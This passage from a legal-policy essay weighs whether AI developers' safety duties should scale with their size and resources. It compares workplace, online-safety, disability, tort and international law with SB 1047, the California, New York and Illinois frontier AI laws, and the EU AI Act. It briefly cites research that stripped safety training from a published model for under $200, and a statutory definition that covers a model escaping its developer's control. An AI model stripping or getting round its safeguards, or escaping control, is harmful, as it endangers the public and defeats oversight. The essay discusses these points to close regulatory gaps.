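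Every employer can take some steps because some cost almost nothing. A firm that can't afford a consultant can still use free services and read published guidance. The Commission's *A Resource for Small Business on the Positive Duty* adds that only responding to reports is not enough, so a butcher who has never had a complaint still has to act.

An employer whose duty depends on its resources could allocate almost nothing to prevention and then plead a lack of resources. The Commission therefore considers whether the budget was sufficient as well as how the employer spent it. By contrast, under section 42 of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, a court deciding whether a public authority was negligent can't question how the authority generally allocates its resources. The difference would matter to an AI developer with two thousand engineers and ten people working on safety. If a court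 couldn't question that allocation, the developer could argue that the ten people had done all they could, whereas under the Commission's approach the court would also consider whether ten were enough.

Scaling a duty to the firm's size makes more sense for preventing workplace harassment than for preventing harm from frontier AI. An employer with six workers can usually expose far fewer people to harassment than one with six thousand, so the firms that have to do less also tend to endanger fewer people. But a small AI developer can endanger as many people as a large one if its model is equally capable.

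### How the UK turned "size and capacity" into user numbers

Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the duties of websites and apps where users share content depend partly on the provider's size and resources. Section 10 requires providers to use "proportionate measures" to keep users from encountering illegal content and to manage the risks of harm. Two factors are relevant "in particular" to what is proportionate: the findings of the provider's latest risk assessment and "the size and capacity of the provider". Section 13 repeats both factors for the protection of children. Neither section mentions cost or practicability, though "in particular" allows them to be considered. Section 10 does not explain whether "capacity" means money, staff or technical skill.

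Ofcom (2024), the regulator, estimated that the new duties cover more than 100,000 services, too many for it to examine the finances of each. Its codes of practice group services by number of users and level of risk, and recommend measures for each group. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that providers count as complying with the relevant duties if they adopt every measure for their group. A provider may choose other measures, but it must record them and explain how they meet those duties.

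The codes define a service as "large" if it has more than seven million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population. Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions* shows that some measures apply to all services, such as the requirement to let users complain. Other measures depend on both size and risk, such as hash matching, in which software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Large services need hash matching if their risk of hosting such images is medium or high. High-risk file-sharing services need it whatever their size. Other smaller services need it only if their risk is high and they have more than 700,000 monthly UK users.

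The more users a service has, the lower the risk at which it must act. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No. 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* would extend this approach to a crisis-response measure, which large services would need at medium risk and all services at high risk. AI legislators could likewise require the largest developers to take a precaution at a moderate level of danger and every developer to take it at a severe one.

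User numbers are a poor measure of capacity, however, since they are mainly evidence of risk. A charity's website might have eight million users and almost no money, while a start-up with half a million users might belong to a rich parent company. Some respondents asked Ofcom to use revenue or employee numbers, either instead of user numbers or alongside them. But if Ofcom relies on user numbers, it doesn't have to argue with each provider about what it can afford.

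The Act also places extra transparency and accountability duties on certain large services. *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026) reports that Ofcom named them on 10 July 2026. According to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026), a service that recommends content enters the top category if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than seven million if it has certain other features. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* lists ChatGPT Search in a separate category for search services with more than seven million users. British law therefore already scales the duties on one AI product by its number of users, though Ofcom applies these duties only to ChatGPT's search function.

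### Undue hardship in American disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for workers with disabilities. An employer can refuse if it proves that an accommodation would cause "undue hardship", which the Act defines as "significant difficulty or expense". Paying $60,000 a year for a sign-language interpreter might be an undue hardship for a firm with 20 employees, but it would hardly be one for a national bank.

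Under the Act, a court considers the resources of the workplace concerned, those of the whole company, and the financial relationship between the two. A bank therefore can't avoid hiring the interpreter merely by showing that one small branch loses money. AI legislation needs a similar rule, because SpaceX's AI business, for instance, could look poor or rich depending on whether a court considered the rest of SpaceX.

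Congress did not set a limit on cost. The House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have presumed undue hardship whenever an accommodation cost more than 10% of the worker's salary. The amendment would have made employers' duties clear, but low-paid workers would have had a right only to cheap accommodations.

Undue hardship is a weaker precedent for AI than it may look. An employer who refuses to provide an interpreter may deny someone a job, a serious loss, but does not endanger anyone. An AI developer claiming the same excuse would be asking to expose other people to a risk it created.

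### Dangers that the defendant did not create

In Goldman v Hargrave (1967), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held Goldman liable for a fire that spread from his land in Western Australia to his neighbours' properties. Lightning had set fire to a gum tree on his land in February 1961. He sensibly had the tree cut down, but then left it to burn out when he could have put the fire out with water. The wind rose a few days later and the fire spread.

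Lord Wilberforce said the law should require an occupier to do what can reasonably be expected of him "in his individual circumstances". The owner of a small property should not have to do as much as an owner with more at stake and greater resources. A small owner who does what he can and promptly asks the threatened neighbour for help may have done his duty. Goldman lost because putting the fire out would have taken little effort or money.

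Poor owners get this concession because the danger came to them through no choice or fault of their own. A frontier developer chooses to train its model, so the case gives it little help. The case would fit much better with a hosting company that finds a stolen model on its servers. A small host might do enough by disconnecting the server and warning the developer, while a court could expect a large host to trace other copies across its network.

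England's Court of Appeal applied the same rule to a natural landslip in Leakey v National Trust (1980). Lord Justice Megaw thought courts should assess the parties' means broadly, without demanding their accounts. That may work for a farmer and his neighbour, but an AI developer disputing a billion-dollar precaution would want the court to examine every figure that helped its case.

### What states owe with limited resources

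Human rights courts and international tribunals apply a similar standard, often called due diligence, to a state's duty to prevent harm by others. In 1988 a London teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot him and his father, killing the father. The police had known of earlier incidents. In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable measures within their powers. The duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden", because police have to set priorities with limited resources. The court found no violation of the right to life in this case.

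The comparison between rich and poor states comes from environmental law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered whether developing countries have lighter duties when they sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It held that their responsibilities are generally the same as those of developed countries, because otherwise mining companies could move to countries with weaker obligations, as shipowners do when they register vessels under flags of convenience. But the chamber accepted that the precautionary approach can require more of some states than of others, depending on their capabilities.

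The full tribunal gave capabilities more weight in its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that a state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases, while a poorer state must do whatever it can. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice also treated a state's capabilities as relevant but did not accept limited means as a general exemption.

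These opinions support a scaled duty that exempts nobody, but they apply to states. A poor developer can decide not to release a model, while a poor country still has a coastline and a population even if it can't afford to regulate them.

### The two families of tests compared

| Regime | Risk | Cost | Practicability | Knowledge | Size and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula, Carroll Towing (1947) | P × L | B | No separate factor | What was foreseeable | Not counted |
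| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, ss 2 and 3, with Edwards (1949) | Weighed against cost | No excuse unless grossly disproportionate | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | What the firm could have known beforehand | Not counted |
| Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, s 18 | (a) likelihood; (b) "degree of harm" | (e) includes whether "grossly disproportionate to the risk" | (d) "availability and suitability" of measures | (c) "knows, or ought reasonably to know" | Not listed |
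| EU AI Act, art 9 | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Not listed | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably foreseeable risks" | Not listed |
| Sex Discrimination Act 1984, s 47C(6) | Not listed; can enter through (a) or (d) | (c) "cost of measures" | (c) "practicability" | Not listed; can enter through (d) | (a) "size, nature and circumstances"; (b) "resources" |
| Online Safety Act 2023, s 10(10) | (a) findings of the risk assessment | Not listed | Not listed | (a) findings of the risk assessment | (b) "size and capacity" |
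| Americans with Disabilities Act, 42 U.S.C. § 12111(10) | Not a factor | (B)(i) "nature and cost" | (A) "significant difficulty" | "known" limitations, § 12112(b)(5)(A) | (B)(ii)–(iii) "overall financial resources"; number of employees |
| Goldman v Hargrave (1967) | Foreseeable consequences | Effort and expense | Ability to remove the hazard | Knowledge of the hazard | "individual circumstances" |
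| Osman v United Kingdom (1998) | "real and immediate risk" | No "disproportionate burden" | No "impossible" burden | Knew or ought to have known | "priorities and resources" |

None of the statutes in the table lists all five considerations. A drafter could add the size and resources factors of section 47C to section 18 of the workplace law, but would have to specify which consideration prevails when two conflict. For example, if a precaution costs $5 million and prevents $4 million of expected loss, the cost is not grossly disproportionate, so section 18 favours requiring it. But a start-up with $3 million in the bank would argue that it cannot afford the precaution.

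### Whether wealth should matter

The practical argument for considering a firm's means is that some duties are beyond some firms' capacity. A firm with eight employees can't monitor its computer network around the clock and also run its business. If the law requires it to, the firm may close or produce documents describing a security team that barely exists. A regulator that knows most firms can't comply may start overlooking violations, and larger firms will notice the weaker enforcement.

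Another argument for scaling duties to a firm's resources is fairness. A program of evaluations and security that costs every developer the same takes a far larger share of MiniMax's revenue than of Anthropic's. Customers can also lose out, because the richest firms face less competition if only they can comply. Ofcom considers a provider's costs partly because high costs can drive useful services out of the country.

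Economists have usually argued that a defendant's wealth should not affect the standard of care, because a precaution costs the same number of dollars whoever pays. In *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?* (1992), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued that this view holds only if people are indifferent to risk. Most people are averse to risk, and a dollar matters more to them when they are poor than when they are rich. Spending the same amount on precautions therefore reduces a poor person's welfare more, so the best standard of care rises with wealth.

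Suppose a $1,000 brake repair would prevent $800 of expected loss to a pedestrian. Under the Hand formula, no driver has to pay for it. Now suppose people care about the share of their wealth they lose rather than the dollar amount. The repair costs a driver with $20,000 5% of his wealth, and a driver with $2 million 0.05%. If the pedestrian has $200,000, the expected loss is 0.4% of her wealth. On this measure, the rich driver should repair the brakes and the poor driver need not.

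Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson replied in *Defining Efficient Care* (1995) that such results depend on the definition of efficiency and the distribution of income. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a broader objection in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). They argued that requiring more care from people because they are rich discourages earning, as a tax does, and also makes the rich overspend on precautions. On this view, a government that wants to help the poor should tax the rich and apply one standard of care to everyone.

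Arlen's argument is also hard to apply to companies, because shareholders, rather than the company itself, feel the loss of a dollar. Billionaires may own a small AI developer while pension funds own part of a large one. For companies, this leaves mostly the practical argument about capacity, together with the concern about competition.

The main argument against scaling the duty to a developer's resources is that victims suffer the same damage whether the developer is rich or poor. They did not choose the developer and can't charge a poor one extra for the danger. Excusing a developer because it lacks money makes them subsidize its business. Liability won't make up for the weaker duty, because a small developer can't pay more than it owns, so small firms may need the positive duty to prevent harm more than large ones do.

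Even Ofcom, which must consider size and capacity, does not guarantee that every service can afford to comply. It accepts that some services may leave the UK because of the cost of its measures. Ofcom says a service's closure may be in users' overall interest if the service causes significant harm and its provider can't afford to deal with that harm. Safe Work Australia takes a similar position on workplaces.

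Scaling duties by resources also gives rich firms a reason to make themselves look poorer. A large developer could train a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few staff and little cash, much as a mining company might look for an undemanding sponsor. Snap, which runs Snapchat, told Ofcom that lighter duties would give smaller services a competitive advantage because they would spend less on safety. Snap has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning applies to any precaution that costs money and attracts no customers.

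The argument for considering a firm's means is strongest when a small firm can give the same protection more cheaply or informally, as the butcher's shop can. It is also fairly strong for moderate harms that grow with the number of users. It is weak for severe dangers that the firm itself creates, because even a developer with little money can withhold its model. Withholding the model may not be enough if thieves can copy its weights, so the developer may have to decide before training whether it can afford to keep the model safe.

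### Whether resources raise the standard or only lower it

Considering a developer's resources can make the standard stricter or more lenient than the Hand formula. Suppose a precaution costs $12 million and prevents $10 million of expected loss. The Hand formula would not require any developer to take it, although the gross disproportion test very probably would require all of them to. A court that considers resources could require it of Anthropic and excuse a start-up. If the cost fell to $5 million, the Hand formula would require every developer to take the precaution, but the court might still excuse the start-up.

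The effect therefore depends on which standard the legislature adds the factor to. Adding it to the Hand formula could raise the standard for rich firms and lower it for poor ones. The gross disproportion test already requires every firm to spend more than the expected benefit, so adding the factor there would mostly lower the standard.

Regulators have said that a firm with greater means may have to do more. The Australian Human Rights Commission says it may expect a well-resourced employer to spend money to overcome obstacles to a measure. Ofcom placed significant obligations on some large, low-risk providers because of their "greater resources and reach". Lord Wilberforce and the law of the sea tribunal likewise said that those with greater resources should do more. But these statements come from guidance, advisory opinions and a case in which the defendant failed to take a cheap precaution.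 None is a ruling that a rich firm broke the law by omitting something a smaller firm could lawfully have omitted.

In the American case Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration (1995), Judge Richard Posner wrote that even a very wealthy employer need not spend enormous sums on a trivial improvement. A state employee who used a wheelchair wanted her employer to lower a kitchen sink, although she could use a bathroom sink nearby. The state could hardly plead that the cost would ruin it, since it could raise taxes. But an employer could defend itself by showing that the cost was excessive compared with either the benefit of the accommodation or its own financial health.

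Under Posner's approach, a poor AI developer could argue either that a precaution did too little good for its cost or that the developer could not afford it. A rich developer could make only the first argument, but it would still not have to take precautions that failed that test. A legislature that wants the richest firms to do more can't rely on the word "resources" alone, because those firms' lawyers can argue that the factor exists only to protect poorer firms.

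## Choosing which developers the duty binds

A law can bind every firm while taking account of each firm's resources. A legislature can instead use a size threshold to decide which firms owe the duty. British law on corporate crime has an example of each approach.

### Bribery and fraud in British law

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone working for it, such as an employee or a foreign agent, pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The offence covers every company and partnership that does business in the UK, so size affects only which procedures are adequate. Under the Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance, procedures should be proportionate to a firm's bribery risks and to the nature, scale and complexity of its activities. A small firm might brief its staff orally,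 while a large one may need extensive written communication.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, which came into force in September 2025. It binds only large organisations and their subsidiaries. An organisation is large if it met at least two of these criteria in the financial year before the fraud:

- turnover above £36 million
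- total assets above £18 million
- more than 250 employees.

A parent company has to count its whole group when measuring its size. The House of Lords voted to remove the exemption for smaller firms, but the Commons restored it after the government argued that compliance would burden those firms.

Neither offence is a complete positive duty, because the firm commits no crime until somebody pays a bribe or commits a fraud. A company with 240 employees and £35 million in turnover needs procedures against bribery, but the fraud offence doesn't bind it, even if it has £1 billion in assets. Many AI start-ups resemble that company, with few staff and little revenue but a lot of investors' money.

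### What a threshold can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises legislators to decide which developers a law covers by using a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups might use revenue or head count, while one aimed at cyberattacks might use a model's results on hacking tests. The report says legislators should then ask how early a developer can know its own figure, how hard the figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

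Training compute does well on those practical questions. A developer budgets for it before training starts, so it learns early whether it will owe the duty, and the data centre's operator can confirm the amount. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, and text and image models need very different amounts. Developers also increasingly use compute for inference, when a model answers questions, and a training threshold doesn't count this. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law shouldn't rely on training compute alone, though compute could serve as an easy first filter.

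Revenue shows what a firm can pay for, but it lags behind capability, and a threshold based on revenue alone would also bind a supermarket chain that is trying out a chatbot. Head count is no better, because Anthropic and OpenAI employ few people relative to their importance.

Research spending usually rises before revenue does. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Z.ai would pass a threshold of $500 million a year on research spending but not on revenue. However, a carmaker can spend billions on AI research without training a frontier model, and a developer might relabel research as ordinary operating costs. Accounts also understate a developer's use of computing when an investor supplies it at a discount. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this problem by valuing the computing used for training at the average market price of cloud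 computing, regardless of what the developer paid.

Choosing developers by their number of users suits harms that grow with use. But user counts become available too late to cover a theft or an accident before release, and a developer that publishes its model's weights may not know how many people run the model.

Measured capability is the closest measure of danger. A model's ability to find and exploit flaws in banking software matters more than what it cost to train. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and the developer should have secured its computers before then. A developer could also avoid the duty by testing badly or not at all. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough. Outside testing would help, and so would a rule that treats an untested model above a certain amount of compute as dangerous.

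### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers should regulate the large firms that develop frontier AI rather than individual models above a compute threshold. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one way to identify those firms.

Those who favor placing the duty on the firm argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve models. They also point out that much of the danger comes from how a company runs itself. Staff may use a powerful model internally for months, or a spy may steal research methods that apply to every model the company makes. A duty attached to one released model addresses such risks poorly. A duty on the firm can cover its security, internal use of models and management,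 and the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the duty applies to each new version.

Bommasani and colleagues, on the other hand, call generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". They give the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became hugely influential. Their warning is about customary measures, such as head count, that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Spending on AI research is specific to the industry, but the DeepSeek example is still a problem for a threshold based only on spending, because a small firm can build a dangerous model cheaply and fall below it.

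A law could use a model's compute or capability to decide which firms it covers, and then impose duties on the whole firm, including on its security and its internal use of models. The American state laws partly do this.

### SB 1047 and the dispute over start-ups

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on selected data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sets out these figures.

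The bill required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a covered model, to implement safeguards against "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It also barred them from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill took the phrase "reasonable care" from negligence law and didn't make the developer's resources a factor.

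Supporters said that the $100 million test protected start-ups, since hardly any could spend that much on one model. Opponents replied that start-ups depend on models that others publish for free. If a large developer faced liability for what strangers did with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and start-ups would lose the models they build on even though the duty did not bind them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with a start-up, made this argument in 2024 and later co-led the work on the California report. The $10 million test for fine-tuning partially addressed the objection by making anyone who spent more than that, and used enough compute, responsible for the resulting model. Otherwise, the original developer could still be liable.

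Some of the bill's critics feared that it would affect too many firms. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that it might cover the wrong ones, because a threshold based on cost and compute could miss smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous.

### The three state laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute test but dropped the cost test and the duty of reasonable care. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

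All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

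The texts are AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's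 control.

These common duties are light. The transparency report must give details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it needn't mention the model's dangers. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. Under all three laws, a developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore release an extremely capable model without assessing its catastrophic risks.

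Large frontier developers must do much more:

- write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights, use outside evaluators and manage internal use of their models
- review the framework every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
- publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model
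- send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The states differ on the following points.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
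| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Further duties of large developers | Anonymous channel for staff to report dangers | Disclosure of major owners; share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure of major owners; fee; annual independent audit |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions | None in the definitions |

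Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

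The audit can reveal that a developer has ignored its own framework. It isn't designed to assess whether the framework was strict enough, because none of these laws sets a general safety standard for the framework to meet. A large developer's duty to the public is to have a plan and follow it. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the New York legislature's 2025 bill originally went further, prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such prohibition. California and New York mention "due care" proportional to the foreseeable risks only in the findings that introduce their laws.

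SB 53 filters developers first by compute, much as Bommasani and colleagues suggested, and then by revenue, which measures a developer's wealth rather than the danger it poses. The use of revenue was deliberate, since the act requires California's Department of Technology to check that the definition of a large frontier developer still fits "well-resourced" developers. New York made a similar choice when it amended its law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

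The revenue test will soon produce close cases. At its August run rate, MiniMax would finish 2026 with revenue only slightly above $500 million. If it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and these laws apply to it, its status in 2027 could depend on how it counts a few weeks' sales. The laws don't define "gross revenues", so it is unclear, for instance, whether a developer should include the share that a cloud company keeps when it sells access to the model. A drafter should define the term and specify whether it includes that share.

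### Whether federal law has displaced them

Congress can override state laws by statute, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois enacted SB 315 in July despite the administration's strong opposition. There is no clear evidence that a federal statute or a court judgment had displaced any of the three laws by December 2026, but the firm evidence is from the summer, so anyone relying on these laws would need to check for later changes.

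A federal law could also replace some state duties without preempting them. California and New York let their agencies designate an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, which developers may then follow instead of the state's. Illinois lets a developer substitute federal rules for its act more broadly, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's.

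### Splitting the training or the company

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to divide the training. A developer might train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, stop, and later add 5 × 10^25. The three state laws prevent this by counting later training, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, above their threshold of 10^26. California and New York also cover a developer that has started a run and "intends to use" enough compute, so its duties can begin before it passes the threshold. Illinois left those words out of its definition, so a developer there could argue that it isn't covered until the run has used 10^26 operations.

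Dividing the work between two companies is harder to prevent. If one company does the first part of that training and a second does the rest, the finished model is above the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert", which would cover two companies following a joint plan. California's AI chapter has no such definition. All three laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's, but none expressly adds their compute. A drafter should add both, and include anyone who trains part of a model under a common plan.

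A company can't avoid the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue, because the parent's revenue counts. It is less clear whether an investor's revenue counts. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but the definition depends on control, which SB 53 doesn't define. A technology company might own 30% of a developer, supply all its computing and have the exclusive right to sell its models, yet argue that it doesn't control the developer. The statute could treat as an affiliate any backer that pays for most of the training or holds exclusive rights to the resulting models.

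### A rich start-up with no revenue

A laboratory that raised $3 billion from many small investors and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations before selling anything would be a frontier developer under all three laws, but not a large one. If it started selling in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would become large only in January 2028. In Illinois, its first audit requirement would begin 90 days after that.

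The law could solve most of this by replacing the revenue test with thresholds for revenue, AI research spending and available funds, and counting a developer as large if it exceeded any one of them. Britain's fraud offence includes assets among its three criteria but requires a firm to meet two, so a laboratory with 40 employees and no sales would still be exempt. Using the latest four quarters instead of the last calendar year would shorten the delay. Firms would then have less warning, so the law should give them a fixed period, such as Illinois's 90 days, to prepare for duties that take time.

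Some duties can't wait 90 days. If a developer finishes training a model in March, a thief could take the weights in April. The security duty should therefore apply from the start of training, and the law should base it on the model rather than on the developer's income.

### Building on another firm's model

Compute thresholds may also miss firms that fine-tune other developers' models. If a firm downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the finished model is far above the 10^26 threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the firm seems to fall outside their laws. Illinois's wording is less clear, because the firm has arguably trained a frontier model, but not with 10^26 operations of its own.

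SB 1047 would have made the firm responsible only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that fine-tuning with 14.4% improved performance by about 2%, a statistically significant gain. For this model, their threshold would be 4.5 × 10^25 operations, so neither rule would bind the firm.

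Both rules are meant to catch a large increase in general ability, so they miss a cheap change that makes an existing ability available to criminals. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). To cover such cases, a law would have to bind anyone who publishes a frontier model after removing its safeguards, however little they spent. Because this would bind individuals as well as firms, it should impose one narrow prohibition rather than a developer's full set of duties.

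In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the three state laws don't add the teacher's compute to the student's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then count as 2 × 10^26 and pass the threshold. But they acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this saving, so a developer could reasonably challenge a fixed multiplier of ten.

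New York's original bill had a simpler rule that treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, but the amended act dropped it. A drafter who restores that rule should exclude trivial cases, such as a small customer-service model trained to copy a larger one's tone, and require developers to record which models' answers they trained on. Without those records, the regulator would struggle to prove distillation, especially if the developer had collected a rival's answers without permission.

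Extra inference is even harder to count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26. The developer can't know before release how much computing each user will buy, so a threshold that included inference would be very uncertain. It would be better to let the regulator designate models based on capability tests, run with as much inference as a determined criminal could afford.

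### When the threshold gets old

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, has since estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released two months later, exceeded that number. A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. More firms can exceed it as computing gets cheaper, including firms whose models are well behind the frontier. Better algorithms also allow models below the threshold to match the ones that worried the legislature when it chose the number.

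Adding a cost test can make the second problem worse. If a training run costs $120 million today and the price of computing falls by three quarters, the same run will cost $30 million. SB 1047 would then have stopped covering new models of that kind, even though they would be just as capable.

An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, used a test of equivalent performance. It covered a model if the developer used enough compute to expect it to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have kept up with better algorithms, but it would also have covered smaller and smaller firms as the cost of reaching 2024 performance fell. A start-up would have had to predict its model's performance before training to know whether the law applied. The legislature replaced the test with fixed numbers, which were easier to apply but would go out of date more easily.

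Somebody therefore needs the power to revise the threshold. The final SB 1047 gave that power to a state agency from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the compute threshold in the AI Act. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's regulator will recommend any changes to that state's act from 2028, and Illinois's regulator will do the same for its own from 2029. A legislature that doesn't want to delegate the whole decision could let the regulator change the threshold within limits, or let it bring a particular developer under the law after a hearing if tests show that the developer's model is as dangerous as those already covered.

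California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If the regulator could designate developers as bound by the duty, it could act before that legislation passed.

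## Grading duties instead of exempting small developers

Under the American state laws, a developer with a dangerous model and little revenue has almost no duties. A legislature can avoid this by imposing duties on nearly every developer and varying what each must do. The European Union took this approach in the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### What the AI Act requires of every model provider

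Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The provider is the firm that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission said in July 2025 guidelines that it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in the American state laws, so the Act covers many firms that those laws do not.

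Article 53 gives every provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with details of the model's architecture and use. Firms of any size can use the exemption, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

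These duties concern information and copyright. None requires the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model to make it safer, although the second duty helps companies further down the supply chain do so.

### The added duties for systemic risk

The Act reserves its safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also:

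- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's test results and number of users.

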